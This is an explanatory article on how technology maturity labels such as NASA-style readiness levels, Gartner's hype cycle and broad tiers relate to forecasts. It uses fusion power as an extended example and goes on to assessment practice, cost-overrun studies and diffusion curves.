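# Maturity labels for future technologies: how readiness levels, hype cycles and tiers affect forecasts and decisions

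## What a maturity label claims, and what a forecast claims

A maturity label is a category, chosen from a fixed list, that describes how far along a technology is. Engineers rate a new sensor at "technology readiness level 6". Market analysts put a gadget at the "peak of inflated expectations". A policy report lists one invention as "emerging" and another as "speculative". Funders, buyers and regulators act on these labels and tend to treat them as predictions, though even an accurate label may support no prediction.

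### Who issues labels, and for whom

Technology readiness levels (TRLs) rank a technology by the tests it has passed and by how closely the test conditions resembled real use. The usual scale has nine levels, from paper studies of a basic idea to a finished product that has worked in the field. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020), a NASA researcher drew up the first version, with seven levels, in 1974, but the levels were not formally defined until 1989. NASA and the Department of Defense have used readiness assessments widely since the 1990s, and firms in aerospace, oil and gas, and electronics have adopted them too. Project managers use the assessments to track progress, and the officials above them use them to decide whether to commit large sums to the next phase.

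The hype cycle comes from Gartner, a research and advisory company that sells its analysis mainly to businesses. Its analysts draw expectations as a curve over time, in five stages from a trigger through a peak and a trough to a plateau, and mark where they think each technology sits on the curve. Their typical reader is an executive deciding whether to buy now or wait. Because the vertical axis shows expectations, a technology can rise sharply after press coverage even if the technology itself hasn't changed.

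Tiers are broad categories such as existing, emerging and speculative. Risk reviews, academic surveys and foresight studies use them to sort long lists of technologies for legislators, officials and general readers. Each author sets the boundaries without a common standard, so "speculative" may mean physically unproven in one document and merely distant in another.

### Four questions behind one word

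Someone who reads a maturity label may want the answer to any of these:

- What has anyone demonstrated? The evidence is in test records, and it concerns the past.
- What do people expect? Surveys, investment and press coverage give the answer, which concerns opinion today.
- When will the technology arrive, if it arrives at all? Only a forecast can answer this.
- How widely do people use it? This is a matter of counting users, or of following diffusion, the spread of a technology among its possible users over time.

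Readiness levels describe what has been demonstrated, and the hype cycle describes expectations. Tiers tend to mix answers to all four questions without making that clear. This would do little harm if the four answers usually agreed, but they can differ greatly.

### Fusion power as a worked example

Fusion power would make electricity from the reaction that powers the Sun, in which light atomic nuclei join and release energy.

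Researchers have demonstrated much of fusion power in separate pieces. In 2022 the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a US government laboratory that fires lasers at small fuel pellets, reached ignition, the point at which a fusion reaction produces enough heat to keep itself going. In *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, Shankland (2026) writes that NIF is the only machine with a fusion gain above 1. Shankland was writing for Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), a US company that expects its own machine to be next. Fusion gain, written Q, is the energy the reaction yields divided by the energy that goes into heating the fuel. It leaves out the electricity that charges the lasers or runs the magnets, which can be much larger.

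So there are two kinds of break-even, and headlines about "net energy" rarely make clear which one is meant. In *The State of Energy Innovation 2026* (2026), the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, distinguishes plasma break-even, where Q equals 1, from engineering break-even, where the reaction covers everything the plant consumes. Engineering break-even may require a Q of 10 or more. NIF has passed plasma break-even, but no machine has reached engineering break-even.

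Other machines use magnetic fields to hold the fuel as a plasma, a state of matter so hot that electrons come loose from their nuclei. These have produced either strong reactions or long-lasting plasmas. The Joint European Torus in Britain reached a gain of 0.67 in a short pulse in 1997. The WEST reactor in France sustained a plasma for 22 minutes in February 2025, but at a very low gain. No device yet combines high performance with the duration and repeatability that a power plant needs, according to *Global Fusion Energy Trends* (2026), a survey by Fusion for Energy, the European Union's fusion organization.

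The IEA rates several fusion approaches at readiness level 3 out of 9, which means proof of concept for separate components. Level 4 would require plasma break-even in continuous operation, for about ten minutes in a magnetic machine or at about one shot every ten seconds in a laser machine. Ignition therefore did not lift laser fusion to level 4. The IEA presents these thresholds as reasonable rather than fixed and concedes that fusion is harder to rate than other energy technologies, so another assessor could assign a different level based on the same test results.

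Expectations for fusion run well ahead of level 3. Fusion companies raised $4.48 billion in the year to July 2026, the most in six years of industry surveys (World Nuclear News, *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says*, 2026). About 70% of fusion firms still expected private fusion to deliver commercial electricity by the 2030s (Banks, *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn*, 2026). In an earlier industry report, 84% of respondents expected fusion electricity on the grid before the end of the 2030s, and 53% expected it by 2035 (World Nuclear News, *Access to funding remains a major issue for fusion, says industry report*). The drop from 84% to 70% may reflect a loss of confidence or the difference in wording, since commercial electricity is a stricter requirement than a grid connection. The respondents are firms that need investors, which is a reason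 to discount both figures.

Dates for arrival stretch from 2028 to the 2050s. In September 2026 Helion, a US start-up, was still planning to supply Microsoft with electricity by 2028, as reported in TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026). Bob Mumgaard, the chief executive of CFS, told a G20 session that his company's first commercial plant "could put fusion on the grid in the early 2030s", a remark that appears in IANS's *Fusion power could reach US grid by 2030s* (2026). Public programs mostly give later dates, which the IEA has collected:

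| Program | Milestone | Target date |
|---|---|---|
| US federal roadmap | Commercial fusion power on the grid | Mid-2030s |
| South Korea | Demonstration reactor | 2035 |
| ITER, an experimental reactor in France with seven international partners | Q of 10 | 2039 |
| United Kingdom | Prototype power plant | 2040 |
| Typical public roadmap | Sustained sale of energy at a marketable scale | 2040s or 2050s |

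The milestones are not equivalent, and Fusion for Energy cautions that many dates in the field are developers' targets that no independent body has validated. ITER's partners launched the project in 1986 and have already pushed their target date for a Q of 10 back to 2039. Mumgaard replies that the past is a poor guide because computing, materials and trained staff have all improved. Some evidence supports him. Experts who reviewed the early plans for SPARC, the CFS test machine, worried mainly about its superconducting magnets, and Shankland reports that CFS has now tested 13 of the main ones with nearly identical results. The tests are relevant to whether SPARC will exceed a gain of 1, but much less relevant to a power plant, which also needs a fuel supply and durable materials, neither of which the IEA judges ready for scale-up.

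Nobody uses fusion power yet, and nobody has connected a fusion experiment to a generator. Fusion for Energy counts 42 active devices in China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US, but this number measures effort, because it covers machines that researchers and companies are running, building or upgrading. Google and Microsoft have agreed to buy power from plants that do not exist yet, so these agreements also reflect expectation.

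Fusion's readiness level does not show that it has attracted $4.48 billion in investment, and the investment figure might lead readers to assume that fusion already supplies electricity. Its tier depends on the test used. Fusion is existing if the test is a working reaction, emerging if the test is investment and construction, and arguably speculative if the test is a plant that covers its costs.

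### Forecasts, probabilities and calibration

The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) includes predictions of a technology's invention, timing, performance and rate of diffusion under technology forecasting. In the narrower sense that matters for comparison with labels, a forecast is a statement about what will happen by a date, ideally with a probability. For example, "There is a 25% chance that a fusion plant will sell electricity to a public grid before January 1, 2036" is a forecast (the number is invented). Mumgaard's "could" is not quite a forecast, because someone can say it in good faith whether they think the chance is 5% or 80%.

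A probability is a number from 0 to 1 (or 0% to 100%) for how likely an event is. Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the events occur. A weather forecaster is well calibrated at 70% if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Calibration describes a set of forecasts, so a single outcome is weak evidence about a forecaster's calibration. If a fusion plant starts selling power in 2035, a forecaster who gave that a 25% chance was not necessarily wrong. Fusion power will arrive at most once, so the practical check is the same forecaster's record on other questions.

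A good forecast also needs more than calibration. Someone who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning will be well calibrated but won't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. The National Research Council considers a forecast successful if decisions based on it turn out better than they would have without it. This standard is sensible but hard to apply, because nobody sees what would have happened without the forecast.

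### Three kinds of scale

Labels often come with numbers, and how much arithmetic those numbers will bear depends on the type of scale.

- On a nominal scale, numbers or names only tell things apart. The number 40 bus is not twice the number 20 bus, or more of anything.
- An ordinal scale gives an order but no distances. In a marathon, the runner in second place may finish one second behind the winner and ten minutes ahead of the runner in third.
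- An interval scale has equal steps. The rise from 10°C to 15°C is as large as the rise from 20°C to 25°C, so averaging a week's temperatures makes sense.

Calendar dates form an interval scale, so one can average several experts' estimates of an arrival year. Readiness levels are ordinal, and fusion shows how uneven the steps can be. According to the IEA, tokamaks (doughnut-shaped magnetic machines) produced their first fusion, roughly level 3, in 1968, and many people expect ITER to be the first tokamak to reach level 4, by 2040. That single step would take up to 72 years. CFS, working on the same type of machine, hopes to go from level 3 to level 6 or 7 by the early 2030s.

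Averaging levels works badly for the same reason. A project with one component at level 9 and another at level 3 has a mean of 6, but neither component is at level 6, and the weaker one may cause the whole project to fail. The stages of the hype cycle follow an order in time, but the curve peaks early, so a higher point on it does not mean a technology is further along.

### What labels have going for them, and how to test them

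Maturity labels are quick to assign. The IEA made 50 upgrades to the readiness levels of energy technologies in 2025, a year of advances in fields as different as solid-state air conditioning, sodium-ion batteries and geothermal power. Making 50 defensible probability forecasts would have taken much more work.

They also give people from different disciplines a common vocabulary, up to a point. GAO observes that readiness levels are about the only thing US agencies' technology evaluations have in common, but that scientists, program managers and systems engineers each interpret readiness in their own way, with variable results.

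Probably the best argument for readiness levels is that they need no probability estimate. An assessor works from test records that a skeptic can inspect today, while a forecast can't be checked until its date arrives. GAO traces cost growth and delays in many government programs to overly optimistic assumptions about maturing a technology. The same optimists might give an equally optimistic probability if asked for one, but a demand for test results is harder to evade. However, a readiness level covers only the present. GAO describes it as an evaluation at one point in time, which can point to specific risks but does not assess how large they are.

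Whether labels are worth that price is partly an empirical matter, and it comes down to three tests.

- Do labels track real development and use? If they do, technologies with higher labels should tend to finish sooner, overrun their budgets by less and end up with more users.
- How much uncertainty do they hide? Replacing a precise estimate with the category it falls into is called coarsening. Under a rule that calls everything below even odds "speculative", a 10% chance and a 40% chance look the same, though few people would prepare for them in the same way.
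- How do they change decisions? Some funders use a label as a gate, a rule that releases money or approval only at a given level. AI companies promise extra safeguards once a model reaches a level of ability that they set in advance. A label that predicts rather poorly could still improve such choices, and an accurate one could make them worse if people read a record of past tests as a date of arrival.

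## Technology readiness levels: what they certify and what they predict

### From seven levels to nine

NASA's researchers and mission planners had different ideas of what proved a technology ready, so in 1974 Stan Sadin, a NASA researcher, drew up a scale to give them a common standard. Sadin, Povinelli and Rosen (1988) described the scale, then with seven levels, in *The NASA technology push towards future space mission systems*, a conference paper that a journal published in 1989. NASA planners had a nine-level list by about 1993, and Mankins (1995), of NASA's Advanced Concepts Office, published the first detailed account of all nine in *Technology Readiness Levels*. The US Department of Defense issued guidance on the levels in 2003 and the European Space Agency published a handbook in 2008, according to NASA's chronology (2023). The IEA has since added levels above 9 to cover market uptake.

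The official definitions depend on a few engineering terms. A breadboard is a rough assembly of parts, built to test whether they work together without trying to match the final size or shape. The operational environment is the setting of real use. A relevant environment is a test setting that reproduces the most important and most stressful features of the operational environment.

| Level | What someone has shown | An example from Mankins |
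|---|---|---|
| 1 | A basic scientific principle holds | Studying how the strength of a new fiber varies with temperature |
| 2 | Nothing new by experiment, but someone has worked out a possible use | Proposing thin-film devices made from a newly found superconductor |
| 3 | Analysis and laboratory work both support the key idea | Producing the super-cooled hydrogen that a proposed rocket propellant depends on |
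| 4 | The basic parts work together in a laboratory | Running a new flight-control method on bench-top equipment with simulated inputs |
| 5 | The parts work with realistic supporting equipment in a simulated environment | Building a new solar material into an array and testing it in a vacuum chamber |
| 6 | A representative prototype works in a relevant environment | Flying a small working model of a new radiator on the Space Shuttle |
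| 7 | A prototype at or near full scale works in the operational environment | The Mars Pathfinder rover, as a trial for later small rovers |
| 8 | The finished system has passed its qualification tests | Loading and testing a new control program on the orbiting Hubble telescope |
| 9 | The finished system has done its job in real use | Running a new software tool in mission control |

Mankins attached a rough cost to each level. He expected level 4 to take several times the investment of level 3, and level 5 several times that of level 4. Level 8 is typically the most expensive because engineers have to build and test the actual system. Level 9 costs less; his example was the launch plus 30 days of operations. NASA may build only one copy of a spacecraft, so level 9 can mean that a single unit worked for a month.

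### How an assessment works

An assessment team first decides which technologies are critical and should be rated. In GAO's method, a technology is critical if the system needs it to meet its requirements within cost and schedule, and if it is either new or used in a new way. The team usually starts from a work breakdown structure, which divides the system into smaller and smaller pieces. It asks technical questions about each piece, such as whether anyone has modified it or whether it will have to perform beyond its original design, and program questions, such as whether gaps in knowledge could delay the schedule. A piece goes on the initial list if at least one answer in each set is yes. The team then confirms or changes the list.

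A technology left off the list of critical technologies gets no readiness rating, so its immaturity can go unnoticed. GAO found that the US Navy's 2015 assessment of the Columbia-class submarine, a $126 billion program for 12 vessels, left out several technologies that GAO considered critical. Congress may have lacked full information about the risk as it committed more money. The Army failed to count some technologies in its Crusader artillery system as critical, partly because it had long experience with them.

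The oil and gas industry tends to rate everything. A consultant interviewed for *Technology Readiness Levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015) described spreadsheets that list every nut and bolt of every piece of equipment. This avoids omissions, but it takes a lot of work and can make the few parts that matter hard to find.

The team then defines the relevant environment for each critical part by identifying which features of real use are most likely to make it fail, and looks for tests that reproduce them. For Mankins's radiator, which used liquid droplets, the likely causes of failure were weightlessness, vacuum and heat acting together, so it had to be tested in space. A radiator with different likely causes of failure might reach level 6 through ground tests, at much lower cost.

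The assessment team reviews the evidence last. GAO's criteria for level 5 include test results from a breadboard working with its supporting elements, and an account of how the test setting differed from the expected real one. For level 6, the prototype should be close to the final design in performance, weight and volume, and the tests need enough repetitions to be statistically significant. The team may agree on a level, ask for more data, or conclude that the test was too unlike real use to support any rating. If members still disagree, the report should include both views and the evidence for each.

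Ratings can fall as evidence improves. On a joint US weather satellite program, only 1 of 14 critical technologies was mature at the start, and further verification by the contractor showed that one of the 14 was less mature than its rating. Experts GAO consulted estimated that a rating stays valid for one to six months, depending on how fast the technology changes.

### A level belongs to a part in a particular use

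Olechowski and colleagues report that NASA's handbook places a component at level 9 only if an identical unit has worked in an identical configuration and environment. The same unit in a different configuration drops to level 5. A battery that has powered cars for years would therefore not be at level 9 for use in a satellite, because it has not operated in vacuum or under radiation. Mankins applied the same rule to upgrades, so a new engine for a launch vehicle that already flies starts again at whatever level its own tests support.

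A statement such as "lithium batteries are at level 9" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a particular design and use. The 2026 paper *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* applies each readiness level to one specified implementation of life-support equipment, and assesses separately whether the equipment would keep people healthy.

Broad names cause a related problem, since one name can cover parts of very different maturity. *The Habitable Exoplanet Observatory (HabEx) Mission Concept Study Final Report* (2020) describes a proposed space telescope for studying planets around other stars. Its study team divided the technologies as finely as was reasonable, to avoid the "obfuscation" of grouping many together. The team expected to have ten at level 4. Someone rating "space telescopes" as a whole could defend level 9, since several have flown.

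A NASA official asked Olechowski and colleagues whether a level 9 vehicle drops to a lower level when engineers replace one small part with a less mature one. NASA's written guidance suggests that it does, but the interviewers found no general agreement on this question.

### Fifteen problems in practice

Olechowski and colleagues interviewed 19 people who worked with readiness levels at seven organizations: NASA, Raytheon, BP, Bombardier, John Deere, Alstom and Google. They also collected company and industry guidelines. They marked every mention of a difficulty and grouped similar ones into 15 challenges.

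| Group | Challenges |
|---|---|
| System complexity | Integration of parts; maturity of interfaces; which parts to assess; new parts or environments for a proven system; which low-rated parts to fix first; readiness of the whole system; displaying hundreds of ratings |
| Planning and review | Matching levels to project milestones; waivers; back-up technologies; effort needed to reach the next level; likelihood of reaching it; planning future products |
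| Validity of the assessment | Subjective judgment; an imprecise scale |

The complaint best grounded in engineering was about integration. Assessors rate parts one at a time, but a change to one part often forces changes to its neighbors. An engineer at Alstom, which made power systems, said that a technology is not ready "unless it integrates with what's around it". A BP manager with 18 years in the industry traced many of its big mistakes to poor management of interfaces, the points where parts connect. Some experts reply that the scale already covers integration, because levels 6 and 7 require a working prototype of a system or subsystem. That seems fair for the upper levels, but a part can reach level 4 or 5 before anyone has connected it to the equipment it will work with.

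TRL ratings are subjective partly because of incentives. The person who knows a complex technology best is often its developer, who may want funding or may not want to admit that past spending was a mistake. A manager at John Deere said that whoever favors a technology "will interpret the TRL higher than everybody else".

The scale would be imprecise even with honest assessors. The terms "demonstration", "validation" and "proven" do not specify a test, and a technology may pass some tests and fail others. At Bombardier, the aircraft maker, one reviewer would ask for a physical test when another thought a simulation was enough. Alstom's divisions used at least three versions of the scale.

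Evidence from nineteen people can show that such problems occur, but not how common or damaging they are. Tomaschek, Olechowski and colleagues (2016) tried to rank the problems in *A Survey of Technology Readiness Level Users*. They sent a questionnaire to about 5,370 members of a systems engineering society and also posted it online. Each respondent saw 15 sets of five challenges and picked the most and least critical in each set, so they couldn't mark everything "very important" as they could on an ordinary rating form. Integration, interfaces, modifications to existing systems and overall system maturity ranked as the most critical. The ranking comes from 167 usable responses, 61% of them from aerospace and defense, where systems are unusually complex. It is also based on opinions about the scale's problems. A direct test of subjectivity would have two independent teams rate the same parts,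 and Olechowski and colleagues listed repeatability as a subject for future research.

### Do mature technologies stay on time and on budget?

The case for using readiness levels to predict cost and delay started with a small 1999 study, in which GAO compared the levels of key technologies at the start of product development with what happened afterwards.

| Product | Levels at the start | Cost growth | Schedule delay |
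|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche military helicopter | 3 to 5 | 101% | 120% |
| Brilliant anti-armor munition | 2 to 3 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
| Ford Jaguar car | 8 | None | None |

Both of the troubled products were military and both of the successful ones were commercial, so the table cannot separate the effect of immature parts from that of military procurement. GAO notes that changes in scope, funding and pace also pushed up the cost of the Comanche.

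Larger comparisons within the Department of Defense avoid that difficulty. In a 2006 review of 52 weapon programs, GAO found that research and development costs had grown by an average of 34.9% in programs that began with immature technologies and 4.8% in the others. The next year's review, *Defense Acquisitions* (2007), covered 62 programs and reported development cost growth of 32.3% for programs with immature technologies and 2.6% for those with mature ones. Olechowski and colleagues, who use level 7 as the dividing line, add that the less mature group ran 20 months late on average and that its unit costs rose by 30%.

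The gap is large and appeared in consecutive years, although the two reviews probably share many programs and so are not independent. It doesn't show how much of the overrun came from immaturity. Programs that accept unproven parts may be more ambitious in other ways, or have more optimistic managers. Some of the difference may also reflect poor early estimates, because GAO measured the 2006 growth from each program's first full estimate, and the cost of an unproven technology is hard to estimate. Comparing two groups also can't show whether level 5 is any better than level 3.

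Olechowski and colleagues cite two further studies. Katz and colleagues examined 37 Defense Department weapon systems and found that guidance on technology maturity had a statistically significant effect on schedule overruns. Azizian and colleagues found no significant correlation between conducting a formal readiness assessment and the quality or performance of the resulting program.

These results are compatible because Azizian and colleagues studied the act of assessing, and a program can go ahead even after an assessment correctly reports that a part is at level 4. The Army's Future Combat Systems had spent $12 billion over five years when GAO reported that 42 of its 44 critical technologies were still immature. If levels help, it is probably because managers delay a commitment or choose a different part in response. The absence of a significant correlation also doesn't show that assessments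 make no difference.

### Four assumptions behind schedule forecasts

Managers want to know how many years remain, as well as being warned that immature parts are risky. El-Khoury and Kenley (2014), in *An Assumptions-Based Framework for TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models*, sorted the forecasting methods by how much each one assumes and tested the assumptions on two data sets.

The NASA set records how long 19 aeronautical technologies spent between levels. The researchers who compiled it interviewed NASA staff after the fact and filled gaps with guesses when people could not remember. Some of the guesses are easy to spot, as with a graphite-fiber bushing that is listed as taking 1.9 years for each of the eight steps. Only 12 of the 19 technologies reached level 9, and the records for the other seven stop at level 6. The Army set is much larger, with 582 technologies from fiscal years 2005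 to 2009, but El-Khoury and Kenley read the dates from charts of planned schedules, so it shows how long project teams planned to take rather than how long they took.

**Levels mark consecutive points of progress.** This is the least demanding of the assumptions, requiring only that every technology pass through every level in order. It is not quite true. Mankins wrote that some technologies skip the demonstrations at levels 6 and 7, and a part can fall back to a lower level when a test goes badly. But if the assumption is roughly true, a technology at level 6 has fewer steps left than one at level 2, and so fewer chances of delay.

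El-Khoury and Kenley measured how much technologies at the same readiness level differ in the time they still need to reach level 9. The standard deviation, roughly how far a typical technology falls from the average, was above 10 years for every level up to 5 and 5.6 years at level 6. They took this drop as support for GAO's view that risk becomes low at around level 7.

One aircraft technology accounts for most of that drop. Tiltrotors, which allow the V-22 Osprey to take off like a helicopter and cruise like an airplane, took 22 years to get from level 5 to level 6. Without the tiltrotor, the standard deviation calculated from the NASA table is about 4.6 years at level 5 and 4.4 years at level 6. The spread still narrows over the whole scale, from about 6.4 years at level 1 to 3.7 at level 7, which supports the general claim, but the evidence for a sharp threshold depends on the tiltrotor.

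Leaving the tiltrotor out of an actual forecast would be a mistake, because funders need to allow for rare, very long delays. A high level also doesn't guarantee a short wait, since the 12 technologies took between 0.6 and 13 years to get from level 7 to level 9.

All of these figures also understate the uncertainty. The NASA set includes only technologies that reached level 6 or level 9, so it has survivorship bias. It can help estimate how long successful technologies take, but not the chance that a particular technology will succeed. That chance may matter more to someone weighing a technology at level 3.

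**Each step has its own typical duration.** If this holds, a planner can use past times for, say, the step from level 4 to level 5 to estimate the next one. El-Khoury and Kenley ran eight statistical comparisons on the Army data to test whether removing an intermediate level would lose information about time. They added random noise to the data because real schedules vary more than planned ones. Removing a level lost information in all eight comparisons, with a probability below 1 in 10,000 that chance alone would produce such a result.

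That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the test essentially checks that each step takes a noticeable amount of time, and people who plan a project level by level will naturally allot some time to each. Crépin, El-Khoury and Kenley provide better support. They found that nuclear projects at the Department of Energy had step times similar to NASA's, although that data set was also small. For practical use, El-Khoury and Kenley recommend the median, since a single outlier, such as a tiltrotor, can distort an average.

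In the NASA data, technologies that moved quickly through the early levels tended to keep doing so up to level 5. The correlation between the time from level 2 to 3 and the time from level 3 to 4 is 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Evenly spread guesses, like those for the bushing, would push this number up.

After level 6 the pattern disappears. The correlation between the first step and the step from 6 to 7 is -0.07, and between the first step and the last it is -0.61. The second figure suggests that technologies that started slowly may have finished faster, but neither number is reliable with only 12 technologies. El-Khoury and Kenley suggest that the pattern breaks when a technology passes from a research laboratory to a team building an operational system. A forecasting method that used each technology's own history reduced the typical error by 15% compared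 with using the median, but they warn that it may have overfitted the small sample, and they advise using the median until someone tests the method on more data.

The strongest assumption is that the readiness number itself measures maturity and risk. Formulas that turn a level into an expected overrun depend on this assumption. Published studies have reported R-squared values of around 0.9 or higher for such formulas, which would mean that readiness accounts for about 90% or more of the variation in cost or delay.

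Edmund Conrow, a risk specialist, redid some of the calculations. With the data from one NASA study he obtained an R-squared of 0.26 for schedule change. For another, on spacecraft, he corrected for the number of data points. A curve with enough adjustable terms will pass close to a handful of points whatever they represent, and the adjusted R-squared penalizes this:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) × (n − 1) / (n − p − 1)

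Here n is the number of data points and p is the number of fitted terms apart from the constant. With five points and three terms, an R-squared of 0.9 gives an adjusted value of 0.6. Conrow's adjusted values for the spacecraft study were 0.52 and 0.02, the second of which indicates almost no explanatory power.

El-Khoury and Kenley see a useful correlation between levels and outcomes in the wider literature, though they lacked the data to confirm it. They think levels may help to estimate whether an overrun will happen, but are a poor guide to its size. A technology at level 6 can be harder to finish developing than one at level 2.

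In a more recent study, *Using Technology Readiness Levels to Predict the Future of Nuclear Weapons*, Metcalf, Schendt and Vera (2022) used much more data, the level histories of about 400 components from US warhead modernization programs. They estimated the average time and the spread for each step, then added them up to forecast when all the parts of a new warhead would reach level 8. They found that a program may deliver 80% of its components on time and still finish late, because the slowest 5% to 20% determine the completion date.

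Adding up the spreads this way assumes that the steps are independent. If a slow early step tends to go with another slow one, as in the NASA data, the true spread is wider than the sum. Metcalf and colleagues also acknowledge that their data are biased towards shorter times, because the components that had reached level 7 or 8 were likely to be the easy ones. This survivorship bias affects both the large and small data sets and makes forecasts based on them too optimistic.

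### Averages, weakest links and system readiness

Managers want one number for the readiness of a whole system, and several published formulas produce it by averaging the readiness levels of the parts, weighted by cost.

In the earlier example, a system with one part at level 9 and another at level 3 had a plain average of 6. Weighting by cost can be even more misleading. If the level 3 part accounts for 5% of the cost, the weighted average is 8.7 and the system looks nearly finished, even though an inexpensive part can stop the whole system from working.

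One possible defense is that the average fails only because the levels are unevenly spaced, so that a better-spaced scale would fix it. Conrow supplied such a scale. He asked experts to compare the maturity of the levels in pairs, 36 pairs in all, combined their answers, and scaled the result so that level 9 kept a value of about 9. The curve that fitted best was:

calibrated value = 0.346 + 0.012 × level³

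On this scale level 3 has a value of 0.67 and level 9 has a value of 9.09. The step from 8 to 9 adds 2.6 and the step from 1 to 2 adds less than 0.1, so the experts evidently saw the late steps as far larger than the early ones. The average of the two parts is now 4.88, which corresponds to about level 7.2. The calibrated average therefore makes the system look more mature than the raw average did, even though the level 3 part hasn't changed and the system still can't work without it.

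El-Khoury and Kenley also doubt the calibration because "maturity" has several dimensions, and it is unclear what an expert means by calling one level two and a half times as mature as another. They would prefer to calibrate against something measurable, such as the odds of meeting a schedule. Even with a perfect calibration, averaging would be the wrong operation, because a system usually can't be finished until its slowest part is ready.

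Many organizations give a system the readiness level of its least mature part, a method known as the weakest link. This is safer than averaging the parts' levels but can raise false alarms. A BP manager gave the example of a blowout preventer, the device that seals an oil well in an emergency. Nobody had tested its new valves under the sea, so the valves and therefore the whole preventer were rated level 3, which alarmed senior management. A quick, easy test in a pressure chamber could have moved the valves to level 5.

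Managers need to know how long the system will take. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* gives the rule that a system can't be ready before the start date plus the duration of the longest chain of dependent tasks. Systems with the same readiness levels can therefore take very different amounts of time to finish. If the level 3 part needs six more years of work and fitting it to the other part takes one year, the system is at least seven years away. If the level 3 part is a valve that needs two months in a pressure chamber, the wait is a little over a year.

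Sauser and colleagues at Stevens Institute of Technology proposed a more elaborate solution, the system readiness level. Assessors rate every connection between parts from 1 to 9 on a separate scale, the integration readiness level, and a formula combines these ratings with those of the parts into a single value. This addresses the complaint about integration, but the formula does arithmetic on two ordinal scales, so the problem with averaging now applies to both. El-Khoury and Kenley criticize it for this but, rather inconsistently, also list it as an acceptable substitute for averaging.

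GAO reports that several development programs have used a later version successfully, though its track record is much shorter than that of ordinary readiness assessments. John Deere's engineers tried the original but gave up because the mathematics did not work for them. Olechowski and colleagues doubt that any single number can usefully describe a complex system, and suggest better displays of the separate ratings instead.

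### Rating the difficulty still ahead

Mankins (1998) accepted that his scale needed a second measure alongside it. In *Research & Development Degree of Difficulty (R&D3)* he proposed five ratings for the difficulty of the remaining work, each with a probability of success under a normal research effort.

| Rating | Expected difficulty | Chance of success | What Mankins advised |
|---|---|---|---|
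| I | Very low | 99% | One short effort |
| II | Moderate | 90% | One approach, early enough to switch if it fails |
| III | High | 80% | At least two approaches |
| IV | Very high | 50% | Several approaches, early enough to change the whole system concept |
| V | Needs a fundamental breakthrough | 10–20% | Basic research before any system design |

In his examples, a rocket engine that uses the same propellant as an existing model but has twice the thrust would be rated I. An air-breathing engine that can fly hundreds of times, when existing engines are expendable rockets, would be rated IV.

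Because these ratings come with probabilities, people can combine them in ways that readiness levels don't allow. If a system needs three parts with independent chances of success of 90%, 80% and 50%, the chance that all three succeed is 36%. Adding a second independent approach to the last part, also with a 50% chance, would raise that part's chance to 75% and the system's to 54%, which gives a manager a reason to fund it.

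But the probabilities are expert judgments, and Mankins offered no record of past ratings to check their calibration against. They also have no date attached. "Normal" effort could mean three years or fifteen, so the ratings are not full forecasts.

The advancement degree of difficulty, or AD2, comes closer to a forecast than the readiness level does. Assessors list the activities needed to move a technology from one readiness level to the next, and estimate their cost, duration and likelihood of failure. The assessors' questions cover design, manufacturing, software, testing and operations. NASA's engineering handbook treats AD2 as one half of a technology assessment and the readiness level as the other.

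Few organizations seem to use either measure consistently. Olechowski and colleagues found them in aerospace guidance but not in common practice, and a NASA interviewee said that the agency had no standard process for estimating the effort needed to progress. Some agencies instead write a maturation plan that lists the tasks and resources needed to reach a target level. Alstom staff used the readiness level as one input when estimating the probability of technical success, which they plotted against expected reward.

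BP used a simpler method for a project with more than 500 rated components. Its chart showed how many components were at each level and whether the work left on them was of low, medium or high difficulty. Managers could then distinguish a level 3 valve that needed a routine pressure test from a level 3 component that nobody yet knew how to finish.

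## From proven technology to widespread use

Readiness levels end when a finished system has done its job in real use. Diffusion may then take decades or never begin.

### The S-shaped curve

Diffusion usually starts slowly, because few people have seen the product and early versions tend to be expensive. It speeds up as users show the product to others and prices fall. It slows again when most of the people who might want it already have it. A graph of the share of users over time therefore looks like a stretched S. The simplest formula for it is the logistic curve:

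share of users in year t = L / (1 + e^(−k × (t − t₀)))

L is the ceiling, the largest share the technology will ever reach. The parameter k is the speed of the spread, and t₀ is the year when use reaches half the ceiling.

In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass proposed a version that separates two reasons for adopting a product:

new users this year = (p + q × F) × (1 − F) × m

Here m is the number of possible users, and F is the fraction of them who already use the product. The parameter p represents adoption by people acting on their own initiative, and q represents adoption by people copying existing users.

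Suppose a town has 1,000 households that might buy a heat pump, and p is 0.02, so 20 households buy one in the first year. The table compares a town where people copy their neighbors readily (q = 0.4) with one where they copy them half as much (q = 0.2).

| End of year | Households with a heat pump, q = 0.4 | Households with a heat pump, q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 47 | 44 |
| 5 | 198 | 139 |
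| 10 | 693 | 389 |

The towns differ by three households after two years, a gap small enough to look like chance, but by 304 after ten. So early sales are a weak guide to later sales, even when the formula is exactly right. In practice, m is also a guess, and it can change if the price or the law changes.

### What level 9 leaves out

Readiness levels include none of the quantities in these formulas. For a large plant, the IEA suggests that level 9 requires around 10,000 hours of operation, a little over a year of continuous running, and enough evidence for a lender to accept the technical risk. The remaining obstacles are commercial, financial, infrastructural and regulatory. The IEA also gives each technology the highest level reached anywhere in the world, so a technology can be at level 9 because of one country and unavailable everywhere else.

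The IEA's *Energy innovation has a commercialisation problem* (2026) describes these obstacles, none of which further testing would remove. Carbon capture equipment may work well, but few polluters have a financial reason to buy it. Regulators who want no risk of blackouts tend to favor older grid equipment over newer, proven equipment. In rented buildings, the landlord would pay for better insulation, but the tenant would get the lower bills.

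Price is harder to separate from readiness because it depends on how much people have already bought. The IEA's *Innovation needs in the Sustainable Development Scenario* (2020) reports that the unit cost of solar panels has fallen by about 24% each time the world's total installed capacity doubled. At that rate, ten doublings cut the cost by about 94%, so a solar panel that had just reached level 9 was far more expensive than the panels that eventually sold in large numbers. Costs can also rise with experience, as they did for French nuclear plants in some periods, partly because builders struggled to standardize supply chains.

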